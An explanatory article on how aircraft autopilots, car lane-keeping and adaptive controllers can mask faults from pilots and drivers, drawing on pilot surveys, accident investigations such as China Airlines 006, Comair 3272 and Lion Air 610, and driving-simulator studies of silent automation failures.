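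A newer survey suggests that surprises can be demanding even when nothing bad follows. Ko, Vlaskamp and colleagues questioned 92 commercial, military and private pilots for *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, and 95% had experienced startle or surprise. Automation surprises were among the events that caused the highest workload, along with system malfunctions and severe turbulence.

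### What can pilots report?

A survey can establish that pilots remember being surprised and what they thought was happening, but its estimate of how often surprises occur is less certain. Pilots forget minor events, which lowers the estimate, but those with a surprise to report may be more likely to take part, which would raise it. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that voluntary participation may have biased their estimate.

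In 63% of the surprises, the pilot named a system malfunction as a cause. De Boer and Dekker took most of these answers to mean that the pilot had misunderstood the system, because certified aircraft systems are so reliable. That is plausible, but real malfunctions should be more common in these unusual events than in ordinary flight. Some of the 63% may have involved faults that the automation had been hiding, which the questionnaire did not ask about.

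De Boer and Dekker also used the survey to compare two explanations of surprise. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed that operators become complacent and pay less attention when nothing contradicts their trust in automation. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) proposed that people interpret what they see through their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large, then revise that understanding. De Boer and Dekker favour the second explanation, partly because 59% of pilots reported no loss of trust after their latest surprise and few blamed complacency.

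The evidence for this is weak. One pilot described being surprised for a fraction of a second by something he fully understood, which would hardly change anyone's trust. Too much trust or complacency came up in 38 of the 180 surprises, or 21%. De Boer and Dekker give the figure as 12%, which is the share of all 315 answers. People are also unlikely to be good judges of their own complacency.

Both explanations broadly imply that the operator will stay confident during a masked fault while the margin shrinks. The controller removes both the evidence that would contradict the operator's trust and the mismatch that would make them revise their understanding.

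The pilots noticed 89% of the surprises themselves. An alerting system revealed 7% and a colleague 5%. The survey couldn't count surprises that colleagues prevented, such as when a first officer mentions a growing correction early enough that it never surprises the captain. The 5% figure therefore doesn't necessarily count against Norman's idea that colleagues keep one another informed.

The survey's estimate of how common surprises are has a similar gap, because pilots were asked to recall the last time they had exclaimed in surprise at the automation's behaviour or mode. That wording suits mode surprises, which pilots notice when the aeroplane does something odd, often with time to correct it. But if an autopilot holds the wings level against a fault for an hour and still has enough margin when the flight ends, the pilot has no reason to exclaim and will truthfully report that nothing happened.

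## What do accidents show about faults the automation was compensating for?

Pilots can't report a fault that an autopilot hides until landing. Accident investigations begin only after something has gone badly wrong, but they can draw on flight data recorders, which store the positions of the controls second by second. Investigators can therefore often see which cues the crew had and for how long, even if nobody noticed them.

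Norman argued that crews need to know what the automation is doing. A wheel, lever or column that moves with the automation seems to meet that need. The crews in five airline accidents had such cues:

| Accident | Fault | What the automation did | Cue on the controls | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 006, 1985 | One engine lost thrust | Turned the control wheel left to hold the wings level | Wheel far left of centre | The captain didn't notice the wheel |
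| Comair 3272, 1997 | Thin ice on the wings | Turned the wheel right against a steepening left bank | Wheel turned against the turn | No sign that they noticed in time |
| Sriwijaya Air 182, 2021 | One thrust lever did not move back | Pulled the other lever back further | Levers apart, wheel turned right | Did not monitor the levers, and may have misread the wheel |
| China Airlines 140, 1994 | None; the crew had selected the wrong mode | Trimmed nose-up against the pilot's push | Heavy push needed | Felt the force but did not trace it to the trim |
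| Lion Air 610, 2018 | One sensor gave a false reading | Trimmed nose-down repeatedly | Heavy pull needed, trim wheels turning | Kept trimming back, but did not switch the electric trim off |

The automation was compensating for a fault in only the first three cases. In the other two, the pilots felt strong forces and had to work out their source.

### A wheel far off centre

China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco when its right outer engine did not speed up with the other three. About a minute and a half later, that engine stopped producing thrust. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed in *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V, 300 Nautical Miles Northwest of San Francisco* (1986).

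Pilots normally counter uneven thrust with the rudder, but this autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers (panels on the wings). It turned the control wheel to the left, and the wheel had to go further as the aeroplane slowed:

| Time | Wheel, left of centre | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | 20° | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9°, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
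| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 64° right |

In the first 73 seconds of the table, the wheel turned another 16 degrees while the bank changed by about 1 degree. By 10:14 the heading had drifted only about 4 degrees. The attitude display would have shown a steady aeroplane until the autopilot ran out of authority. The aeroplane then began to roll the other way.

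The crew knew that the engine had failed, but they didn't know how much of the control authority the autopilot had already used. The captain was watching the airspeed fall. His hands were not on the wheel, and he did not regularly look at it. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aeroplane rolled over and dived. He recovered at about 9,500 feet, after coming out of the cloud. Two people were seriously injured.

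According to Boeing's training manual, if an engine failed with the autopilot engaged, pilots were to add thrust and trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred. The captain had trained at Boeing. He needed the wheel's position to judge how much rudder to use, but he used none before he lost control.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. It thought he would probably have been more alert to the uneven thrust if he had been flying by hand. The report cites Kessel and Wickens, and Young's 1969 experiment, as evidence that people make poor monitors. Those experiments are a better comparison than the MIT landing study, because a pilot flying this 747 by hand would have had to hold the wheel further and further to the left.

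### Fourteen seconds of warning

The cue was much briefer in the Comair accident. Flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer EMB-120 with 29 people on board, was approaching Detroit through icing cloud on 9 January 1997. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), thin, rough ice had probably built up on the wings, and the pilots may not have been able to see it.

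The autopilot levelled off at 4,000 feet and began a left turn. At 15:54:10 the bank reached about 23 degrees, and the autopilot started turning the wheel to the right to stop it from steepening. Fourteen seconds later the bank had still increased past 45 degrees, and the autopilot disconnected itself. The wheel swung from 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left, and in less than two seconds the aeroplane was almost upside down. The pilots responded within a second but could not recover, and everyone on board died.

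The cue was weak for much of that time. The wheel had moved no more than 10 degrees until about eight seconds before the upset. The pilots were also busy adding power, and the captain was pointing out a low-speed indication to the first officer.

According to the NTSB, a pilot lightly holding the wheel would have been more likely to notice it turning right during a left turn. But the pilot could not have felt the growing force without disconnecting the autopilot.

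The Comair wheel moved roughly as fast as in the slow roll faults that Vreuls and colleagues simulated. Pilots in the simulations took about seven seconds on average to deal with those and similar pitch faults, but unlike the Comair pilots, they were expecting trouble. An attentive pilot holding the wheel might just have caught the problem in the 14 seconds available.

The column also had an artificial cue, a stick shaker that vibrates to warn of a stall. On an EMB-120 with a clean wing, the shaker activated at an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) of 10 degrees, and the wing stalled at 18. Wind-tunnel tests found that a similar wing with thin, rough ice and a small ridge could stall at 5 or 6 degrees. The shaker did not activate before the upset because its designers had set it for a clean wing.

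The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would likely have noticed the increasing force and changed what they were doing. That is plausible, but two of the Delft pilots flew an iced aeroplane into a stall by hand. The Comair aeroplane was also descending, turning and slowing, and a pilot flying it by hand could have attributed the different feel of the controls to any of these changes.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the FAA's failure to set adequate certification standards and minimum airspeeds for icing, and to make sure that airlines adopted an approved de-icing procedure. The crew's decision to fly slowly in icing with the flaps retracted also contributed, as did Comair's unclear guidance on airspeeds. The NTSB didn't include masking by the autopilot in the probable cause, but it did recommend that crews of propeller airliners like this one disconnect the autopilot whenever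 they switch on the anti-ice systems.

The recorded wheel positions are also somewhat doubtful, because the NTSB had found anomalous flight-control values on seven of the eight EMB-120 recorders it examined, including this one. The wheel's general movement to the right is plausible, since it fits with the autopilot countering the bank, but the exact angles may be less reliable.

### Thrust levers that moved apart

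Sriwijaya Air 182, a Boeing 737-500, crashed into the Java Sea within five minutes of taking off from Jakarta on 9 January 2021, killing all 62 people on board. Its autothrottle moved the thrust levers, so the crew could see and feel what the automation was doing. AIN's news article *SJ-182 Crash Highlights Throttle Failure and Crew Error* (2022) reports that KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, found that a primary cause was an autothrottle malfunction that the pilots failed to monitor adequately.

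During the climb, the autothrottle commanded both levers back to reduce thrust, but the right lever did not move. According to AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021*, the left lever then moved back further than normal to compensate, and the difference in thrust grew.

For example, suppose each engine is producing 100 units of thrust and the aeroplane now needs only 120 in total. Normally each engine would drop to 60. If the right one stays at 100, the left one has to drop to 20. The total is correct, so the speed and climb rate can look normal, but the right engine is now producing five times as much thrust as the left. The autothrottle created this imbalance by correcting the total, and the autopilot had to stop it from rolling the aeroplane to the left.

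The crew had selected a right turn and the control wheel was turned to the right, but the aeroplane rolled left. Its bank angle passed 45 degrees after the autopilot disengaged at about 10,700 feet.

KNKT's contributing factors, as quoted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, include two about these cues. First, complacency and confirmation bias might have reduced the crew's monitoring, so that nobody followed the levers as they moved apart. Second, the wheel may have misled the pilots. A wheel turned to the right normally means that the aeroplane is rolling right. If the pilots saw the wheel but did not check the attitude display, they could have thought the aeroplane was rolling too far right, and their correction would have made the left roll worse.

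The wheel showed the autopilot's command, but the crew needed to know how the aeroplane had responded. When the automation is compensating for a fault, the command and the response can be in opposite directions. It is still an inference that the crew misread the wheel, because a recorder stores pilots' control inputs but not their thoughts. KNKT says only that the wheel "might have" misled them.

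Captains can also turn the wrong way because they distrust their instruments. In the China Airlines 747, the recorder showed the wheel 59 degrees to the right ten seconds after the autopilot disconnected, although the aeroplane was already rolling right. The crew had looked at their attitude displays but thought the displays had failed.

The 737 had a monitor that should have disengaged the autothrottle when the thrust became uneven. According to FlightGlobal, the monitor used spoiler positions to detect this, and KNKT believed that an erroneous spoiler signal, itself a silent fault, had prevented it from working.

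### Forces that the pilots felt

In all three of these accidents, the automation was holding the force on the controls. By contrast, the pilots at Nagoya in 1994 and on Lion Air 610 in 2018 held a large force themselves, so they could not miss the cue.

The first officer was flying China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600, towards Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. The crew then engaged the autopilot while still in that mode. The first officer pushed the control column forward to descend, but the autopilot was set to climb and moved the horizontal stabiliser from about 5 degrees nose-up to more than 12, close to its limit.

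The push made the autopilot trim nose-up, as with the light-aircraft autopilots described earlier. The first officer could feel the result, and he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. But a heavy aeroplane, a jammed control or an autopilot that had not disengaged could equally have caused the force he felt. When the captain took over, the autopilot was off but the trim was still far nose-up. The engines then went to high thrust, which raised the nose further, and the aeroplane stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

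The Japanese investigators listed many causes, including the accidental selection of the mode and the crew's continued pushing. They also criticised the lack of a direct warning to the crew of the abnormal trim.

Lion Air 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. The angle-of-attack sensor on the captain's side read about 21 degrees too high. The aeroplane's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) trimmed the nose down when the angle of attack became too large in manual flight with the flaps up. MCAS used only one of the two sensors, and because of the false reading it kept trimming the nose down.

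MCAS could run the trim for nearly ten seconds at a time. A pilot could stop it with the electric trim switches, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the automatic trim from running nose-down, but Boeing disabled that protection for MCAS. Boeing also did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

The captain used the trim switches more than 20 times to bring the nose back up. Each time, he removed the force he had just felt, much as the Delft pilots kept trimming away the evidence of ice. Trimming was the right immediate response, but it also restarted the cycle. He then handed control to the first officer, apparently without explaining how much trimming he had needed. The first officer trimmed for shorter periods, and the force grew until he could not hold it. The aeroplane dived into the sea, killing everyone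 on board.

The crew had other warnings to attend to at the same time. The captain's stick shaker was active for nearly the whole flight, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. These symptoms came from the same bad sensor, but they suggested a stall or an instrument problem. KNKT identified nine contributing factors, including the use of a single sensor, the lack of information about MCAS and poor coordination in the cockpit.

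A different crew had flown the same aeroplane with the same fault the night before. After several nose-down trim movements, the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain switched off the electric trim with the cutout switches, and they flew on to Jakarta trimming by hand. The heavy column led this crew to a correction that worked, although they did not know about MCAS or the faulty sensor. They also had a third pilot in the cockpit, so the crews' responses to the force may not fully explain the different outcomes.

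The crews at Nagoya and on Lion Air 610 could not tell from the control force alone what was causing it, and they needed to connect it with the trim before they ran out of altitude.

### What happens when the autopilot lets go

*Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a National Research Council report written for NASA, lists autopilot disconnects while the aircraft is out of trim among the sudden changes that can set off dangerous oscillations. The pilot's corrections get out of step with the aircraft's movements, so each correction makes the next swing worse.

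A sudden change of this kind is dangerous when how the pilot steers no longer suits how the aircraft responds. A pilot who doesn't know that the trim is wrong expects small inputs to be enough. When the nose moves sharply, the pilot makes rapid, forceful corrections, and severe oscillations generally occur only under this kind of tight control. Pilots usually make only occasional, well-practised inputs, so an aircraft can seem to handle well until a pilot has to take over unexpectedly.

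The National Research Council describes a 1960 case in which the pitch stability system of a T-38 military trainer began to oscillate gently by itself. The pilot switched it off and tried to steady the nose, and within a cycle or so the aircraft was swinging between plus and minus 5 g, later rising to about 8 g. The oscillation stopped only when the pilot stopped trying to correct it. The case shows how quickly things can go wrong after a pilot takes over from automation, though it did not involve an airliner with a hidden offset. A Boeing 777 also oscillated after take-off during flight tests because its stabiliser was mistrimmed.

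Some controls also give the pilot no sign that an actuator can't keep up. In some older hydraulic systems, the control resists further movement when the actuator reaches its maximum speed. Fly-by-wire controls usually remove this cue, so the pilot can keep commanding faster movement than the actuator can deliver.

The report cautions against blaming pilots for such events. Investigators can often find a sequence of actions that would have saved the aircraft, but the pilot usually could not have worked it out in time. The same caution applies to accident reports that explain what a crew would have noticed with their hands on the controls. The criticism seems fair for the 747, where the captain had more than three minutes to notice the wheel, but less so for the Comair aeroplane, where the crew had seconds.

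### The faults that crews caught

Accidents are a biased sample, because there is usually no investigation when a pilot feels a pull, finds the cause and lands safely. These accidents are therefore weak evidence that pilots rarely make good use of control feel.

Measuring how often crews notice masked faults requires counting the faults they corrected as well as the accidents. Suppose that crews encounter 1,000 masked faults that would each cause a crash if nobody noticed. If they notice 990 in time, there will be ten crashes, and if they notice only 500, there will be 500. In both cases, investigators will find a missed cue in every crash.

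Crews don't reliably report hazards they survive. After the Comair accident, the NTSB surveyed pilots who were flying near Detroit at about the same time. Nine of the 11 who replied had encountered icing, but only one of the nine had filed a pilot report. Of the other eight, two said the ice matched the forecast, one said the radio frequency was congested, and one said the crew had been too busy. These reports concerned weather, but crews would probably be even less likely to report a slightly odd feel in the wheel.

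The Lion Air crew who landed safely reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements in the maintenance log, along with a warning light connected with the artificial feel system. They did not mention that the stick shaker had kept going or that they had switched off the electric trim. The mechanics and the next crew therefore didn't learn about the most useful cue or the action that had worked.

Sriwijaya's maintenance logs contained 65 reports of autothrottle problems since 2013, according to the South China Morning Post. Somebody had noticed a problem each time, so the accident crew's failure to notice may have been unusual. However, the reports probably covered several kinds of problem, not just levers that had moved apart. The airline could legally fly the aeroplane with the autothrottle out of order, because pilots can move the levers by hand.

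The reports did not lead to a repair either. The Seattle Times' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* (2022) describes how mechanics stopped looking for the fault when their test equipment showed "no faults". A pilot who notices a problem by feel may have trouble convincing mechanics whose instruments show nothing wrong.

Accident reports sometimes include safe outcomes for comparison. The NTSB compared Comair 3272 with Westair 7233, another EMB-120 that lost control in icing. The Westair pilots felt the aeroplane shudder and disconnected the autopilot themselves before the aeroplane reached an unusual attitude. It rolled from side to side several times and lost 600 feet, but they recovered. Having their hands on the wheel when the autopilot disconnected probably helped. They had also switched on the de-icing boots (rubber strips on the wings that inflate to break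 off the ice), and their speed had been below target for about three and a half minutes, compared with ten seconds for Comair. They therefore had more time to notice that something was wrong, and perhaps less ice to deal with.

The same 747 engine had lost thrust on two flights in the days before the China Airlines accident. Both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and landed safely. The NTSB took this as evidence that the accident crew had enough time to respond. But according to the logbook, the engine failed on those flights as the crews were reducing thrust to idle. If the other engines were idling too, there was little uneven thrust for an autopilot to mask, so the earlier crews may have had an easier problem.

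Routine flight data could provide a better sample. The NTSB suggested in its Comair report that airlines could use regular recorder readouts to monitor trends. The same data could show how often an autopilot holds the wheel far off centre on ordinary flights, and how long the wheel stays there before someone retrims or disconnects the autopilot. The data would not show whether the pilots felt the wheel move, saw it move, or found the problem some other way.

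## Can drivers detect a small steering error in an automated car?

The captain of the China Airlines 747 had more than three minutes to notice how far the autopilot had turned his control wheel. Drivers usually have much less time. If an automated car stops turning on a typical British motorway bend at 70 mph, it crosses the edge of its lane after about 2.7 seconds, or about 1.6 seconds on a rural bend at 60 mph. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) calculated these times in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* to give context for their experiment, in which drivers had to catch a constant steering offset without any alert.

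### A constant offset on a bend

Twenty people took part in a simulator study at the University of Leeds, but one was left out of the analysis because they kept moving the wheel while the automation was driving. The simulator showed a car going round a bend at 18 mph on a road three metres wide. Partway through each 15-second trial, the car began to turn slightly more or less than the bend required, and the error then stayed constant. Drivers had to keep the car on the road, and they took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel and then steering by hand.

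The automation replayed a recording of a practised driver, so it could not correct the offset. A real lane-keeping system with a clear view of the lane would steer against an offset in its own motor and mask it. The experiment is closer to Mole and colleagues' example of a car that starts following the wrong road marking.

The researchers measured the urgency of each fault by time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to cross the edge of the lane if nobody intervened. They treated the car as a single point, so half of a real car would already be over the line at the calculated moment of crossing. If the time to lane crossing is seven seconds when the fault begins and the driver takes over after four, three seconds are left.

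The two right-hand columns below come from the straight line that Mole and colleagues fitted to their results:

| Error in turning rate | Error as a share of the bend's turning rate | Time to lane crossing at the start (s) | Average time to take over (s) | Average time left (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.73° a second | 100% | 2.23 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.20° a second | 21% | 4.68 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.52° a second | 9% | 7.12 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
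| 0.30° a second | 5% | 9.55 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

Drivers took longer to respond to milder errors but still had more time to spare. For each extra second before the car would reach the edge, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond and had 0.36 seconds more to spare. If they had waited until the car was a fixed time from the edge, they would have used the whole second. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up the error over time, as Gai and Curry's observer does.

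When drivers took over, they always did so before the car left the lane, although drivers then ran off the road nine times (0.25% of trials). In about 14% of trials, the driver had not taken over by the end of the 15 seconds. This happened with the milder faults, and those drivers may have noticed nothing or been waiting to see whether the drift mattered.

In half of the trials, drivers also had to listen for target letters in a stream of spoken letters, press a button for each one and keep count. This mental load made them take over later, with about 0.1 seconds less time left. It also made their first steering correction about 12% smaller than it would have been with the same time left and no listening task.

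### What drivers could feel

Drivers rested their hands loosely on a wheel that moved with the scene on the screen. They could feel its position change, but a motor turned the wheel, so they did not have to hold a force against the fault. The simulator did not move and had no tyre or engine noise.

Mole and colleagues do not say whether the wheel's movement included the offset. If it did, the most severe fault would have brought the wheel back to straight ahead, which a driver could easily feel. The mildest would have moved it by about a twentieth of the angle needed for the bend, spread over half a second. Drivers probably noticed the mild faults mainly by seeing the car drift towards the edge of the road.

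The drift is hard to see at first because, with a constant error in turning rate, the car's distance from its intended path grows roughly with the square of time. In half the time it takes to leave the lane, the car drifts only about a quarter of the way to the lane's edge.

### How often would a driver be too late?

Mole and colleagues used their results to predict how often drivers would fail to take over in time. If F is the time to lane crossing when the fault begins, the average time left at takeover, in seconds, is about

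0.33 + 0.36·F − 0.10·L

where L is 1 if the driver is doing the listening task and 0 if not. (The full model has another term, but it is close to zero.) For any one driver, the times scatter around that driver's own average with a standard deviation of about 8% of F. The model also lets the averages and the scatter differ between drivers.

A driver needs some time to turn the car back, so Mole and colleagues counted a takeover as unsafe if less than half a second was left. When F is 2 seconds, the average driver without the listening task has 1.05 seconds left, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Half a second is more than three standard deviations below that average, so this driver will almost never be too late. But some drivers are slower, and when the model includes them, it predicts an unsafe outcome in 1.3% of failures without the listening task and 4.4% with it. For faults that allow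 more than four seconds, the predictions are about 0.5% without the task and 1.5% with it.

The predictions for mild faults are less reliable. The model assumes that reactions keep getting more variable as faults become milder, so the predicted risk stops falling. Mole and colleagues themselves find that implausible.

The same driver reacts differently from one trial to the next, and these differences accounted for about 61% of the variation in the predicted times. Differences between drivers accounted for about 35%. Choosing only quick drivers would therefore leave much of the variation in place.

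These figures come from unusually good conditions. The drivers faced a fault in every trial, with no traffic and little else to look at. Earlier studies of takeovers that the car requests suggest that people respond about a second slower the first time. When Mole and colleagues added a second to their model, more than three-quarters of the failures on the motorway and rural bends ended with the car outside its lane. In a real car, drivers might regain some of that time by feeling the car move sideways.

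### Silent and alerted failures

*A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence* (Alambeigi and McDonald, 2023) compared silent and alerted failures in a driving simulator. Without an alert, drivers took over only slightly later on average. But they then manoeuvred more violently and came closer to a collision, so measuring only reaction times would have missed most of the harm.

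The best evidence from real roads comes from a BMW study, *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*. Witt, Raisch and colleagues had 20 people drive on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, with their hands off the wheel. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat could make the car drift towards the right shoulder. Each driver experienced one drift with an urgent warning and then one without.

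In the 18 drives with usable video, drivers began to steer or put their hands on the wheel 0.4 to 1.4 seconds after the car started to move sideways. They were significantly slower without the warning, but the safety driver never had to act before they did. Several cars crossed the lane marking with one wheel, and some drivers reacted so strongly that the safety driver had to help steady the car.

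These results are encouraging, but BMW was testing whether attentive drivers could control the car. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was paying attention and the road beside the car was clear. The silent drift always came second, so participants had already practised once, although they may also have expected another warning. In interviews, eight of the 18 said the system was responsible for the driving, not them, and seven of those eight had never used such a system before. All eight had still grabbed the wheel quickly, but someone who thinks the car is responsible may not keep watching the road for an hour.

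Drivers who look away from the road take longer to respond to a small steering error. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, where "NDRTs" are non-driving-related tasks. Thirty people sat in a moving simulator at Leeds with their hands off the wheel while the car drove at 70 mph. The automation switched itself off twelve times, and each time the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, a cue deliberately made hard to detect. Drivers eventually responded to every failure, but they took over later and left their lane more often when they also had to find arrows on a touchscreen.

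These failures were not completely silent, because a dashboard symbol showed that the automation was off. But a driver looking at the arrows could easily miss the symbol. Louw and colleagues asked whether drivers could detect the failure through "proprioceptive feedback from the vehicle". A driver with no hands on the wheel can't feel the wheel shift, so any physical cue had to come from the car's movement.

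### Sharing the wheel with the automation

In haptic shared control, the driver holds the wheel while a motor applies the automation's steering force to it. The driver can relax and let the wheel turn, or push harder to override the motor. *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, 2015) cites several studies in which this arrangement improved lane keeping or reduced the driver's workload. It should also help drivers notice faults, because they can feel the motor pushing the wheel the wrong way.

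*Correct and faulty driver support from shared haptic control during evasive maneuvers* (Mulder and Abbink, 2011) tested this with sudden obstacles in a simulator. When the obstacle was 1.4 seconds away, correct guidance reduced the share of obstacles that drivers hit from 21.2% to 15.2%. When the guidance failed, drivers hit 64.7% of the obstacles.

Mulder and Abbink compare that figure with 100% for full automation. By this measure, drivers who shared the wheel avoided about a third of the crashes that faulty automation would have caused alone, but they crashed about three times as often as drivers without guidance. Some drivers may have felt the error but had too little time to overpower it, so the crash rate does not measure how many noticed it.

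Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, tested a different kind of fault, in which the automation missed an obstacle and kept steering along the centre of the road. Eleven people drove at 36 km/h under three arrangements. With "active safety", the driver steered, and the automation took over only to avoid an obstacle it had detected. With the autopilot, the driver watched and pressed a button to take over. In the third, the driver and the automation shared the wheel throughout.

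The table shows how many of the missed obstacles drivers hit, and how far before an obstacle the car began to swerve when they avoided it:

| Arrangement | Missed obstacles hit, of 66 | Swerve began, obstacle detected (m) | Swerve began, obstacle missed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active safety | 0 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Haptic shared control | 2 | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| Autopilot | 1 | 11.6 | 8.3 |

There were too few crashes to show a difference between the arrangements, but when the automation missed an obstacle, drivers who were sharing the wheel began to swerve 2.4 metres later, a delay of about a quarter of a second at that speed. They could see the obstacle just as well, and Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that they were waiting for the automation to avoid it. Drivers also had to push against the motor, which was holding the car on the centre line, perhaps too strongly.

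This fault is hard to feel in time because the only cue in the wheel is a missing movement, as in the passive autopilot failures that Vreuls and colleagues simulated. A display may better show what the automation has missed. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Liu and He (2026) tested head-up displays for silent failures with 48 drivers. The displays were designed to show what the system had detected and its planned actions.

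### Does feeling the automation help?

More recently, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared haptic shared control with traded control, in which the automation gives up the steering as soon as the driver applies more than a slight torque. In a virtual-reality simulator at TU Delft, 24 people overtook slower traffic. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcycle that the system had supposedly failed to detect. Drivers reacted sooner and stayed further from a collision under haptic shared control than under traded control.

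The difference in reaction time was large, but George and colleagues measured reactions differently in the two arrangements. Under haptic shared control, the measured reaction time ended when the driver's torque conflicted with the automation's. A firm grip on a turning wheel might register as a conflict before the driver has noticed anything. The gain in time to collision is easier to interpret, but it was much smaller (about a third of a standard deviation, p = 0.03). Drivers in both arrangements had a motorised wheel to hold, so the study does not compare feeling the automation with not feeling it. George and colleagues regard the results as preliminary.

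Drivers also rated their control over the car higher on drives where they reacted more slowly, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A driver's sense of control may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly they will catch a fault.

*Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov, 2022) applied the idea to the accelerator. In a simulator, 24 people drove in slow traffic on a small ring road. In the haptic condition, the pedal became stiffer when the driver pressed it further than the controller's target, and softer when the driver pressed it less. In the automated condition, the controller worked the pedals and the driver only steered and watched.

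After eight minutes, the sensor that measured the distance to the car in front failed silently and reported a gap of 1,000 metres. Under full automation, the car accelerated and five of the 24 drivers hit the car in front, while none did with the haptic pedal. The difference in collisions was not quite significant (p = 0.074), but drivers with the haptic pedal kept a significantly larger gap.

This result is weak evidence about whether drivers felt the fault. Koerten and colleagues had designed the pedal to soften only a tenth as strongly as it stiffened. When the sensor failed, the pedal became slightly easier to press, but the car sped up only if the driver pressed it. A driver who noticed nothing wrong could therefore avoid the crash by continuing to drive normally. Drivers with the haptic pedal could also choose their own distance from the car in front, whereas the automation kept to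 about 6.5 metres.

These studies suggest that drivers who share control with faulty automation usually do better than those who have handed control over. Part of the benefit comes from still doing the task, as in the Illinois tracking experiments. But drivers who share control can do worse than those steering alone, because they may wait for the automation or have to fight it. A weak push from the motor may be too small to feel, but a stronger one is harder to overrule and can steer the car into an obstacle.

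Losing steering guidance can also make driving worse. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) used a computer simulation, without human drivers, in which the guidance force disappeared at the start of a bend. When the simulated driver relied more on the guidance, the car kept its lane better beforehand, but its performance dropped more afterwards. The simulation assumed that the driver would take one second to adapt, so it illustrates the risk but does not measure it.

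None of these driving studies compared hands-on and hands-off supervision of the same fault. Most also used simplified automation. Mulder and Abbink's guidance system dates from 2011, Mole and colleagues played back a recording, and BMW used an existing hands-on system to imitate a hands-free one. The results are better evidence of how people react than of how any car on sale in 2026 would behave.

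### Steering without a mechanical link

In a steer-by-wire car, the steering wheel has no mechanical connection to the road wheels. Sensors read the steering wheel's position, and a motor turns the road wheels. A second motor has to create whatever the driver feels through the steering wheel, so the automation can steer the car without moving the driver's hands.

Bhardwaj and colleagues made some obstacles invisible to the driver but not to the automation. With active safety, drivers hit 19 of these 66 obstacles, often because they would not let the wheel turn. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a steer-by-wire car could swerve anyway. That could prevent some crashes, but they note that handing control back to the driver afterwards might take longer, because the position of the driver's hands would no longer match the direction of the road wheels.

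The same separation can hide a steering offset. A steer-by-wire car can correct for a pull at the road wheels while keeping the steering wheel centred, like the compensating layer in the worked example. The driver then lacks even the off-centre steering wheel that an ordinary column would produce. Whether the driver gets any other sign depends on what the designers programmed the second motor to reproduce.

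## What do adaptive and learned control layers hide from the operator?

Most of the corrections described so far come from fairly simple mechanisms, such as an integrator that sums the error or a motor that runs the trim. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during operation to keep the response as designed. A learned control layer is a neural network or other trained policy that produces or alters the commands sent to the actuators. Both can correct for a change in how the vehicle responds to its controls, the kind of fault that people in the Illinois experiments noticed sooner when they were steering. With such a layer between the stick and the control surfaces, a pilot flying by hand may hardly feel the change.

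The fault still leaves a trace inside the controller. Designers can show this trace to the pilot fairly easily if it is a separate signal, but not if it is only a pattern spread across a network.

### Gains that follow a model

In model-reference adaptive control, a computer stores a model of how the healthy aircraft should respond. The controller then works roughly as follows:

1. The pilot moves the stick, and the computer calculates how the healthy aircraft would respond.
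2. Sensors measure the real response, and the computer takes the difference as the error.
3. The controller changes its gains, the factors by which it multiplies the stick input and the sensor readings, in the direction that reduces the error.
4. The new gains set the next command to the control surfaces.

Suppose the stick is at r, the controller multiplies this by a gain k, and the elevator has an effectiveness b. The aircraft's response is then b·k·r, while the model calls for r. In a healthy aircraft, b and k are both 1. One simple rule for adapting the gain, with time in seconds, is

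dk/dt = (r − b·k·r)·r

If the elevator loses half its effectiveness while the pilot holds the stick at 1, the gain rises from 1 towards 2. After two seconds the gain is 1.63, and the aircraft responds 82% as strongly as it did before the fault. After five seconds it responds 96% as strongly, so the pilot can feel little of the fault.

This controller learns nothing while the stick is centred, because it has no response to compare. It adapts a hundred times more slowly with the stick at 0.1 than at 1. If the pilot flies gently, some time may therefore pass before either the pilot or the controller detects the fault.

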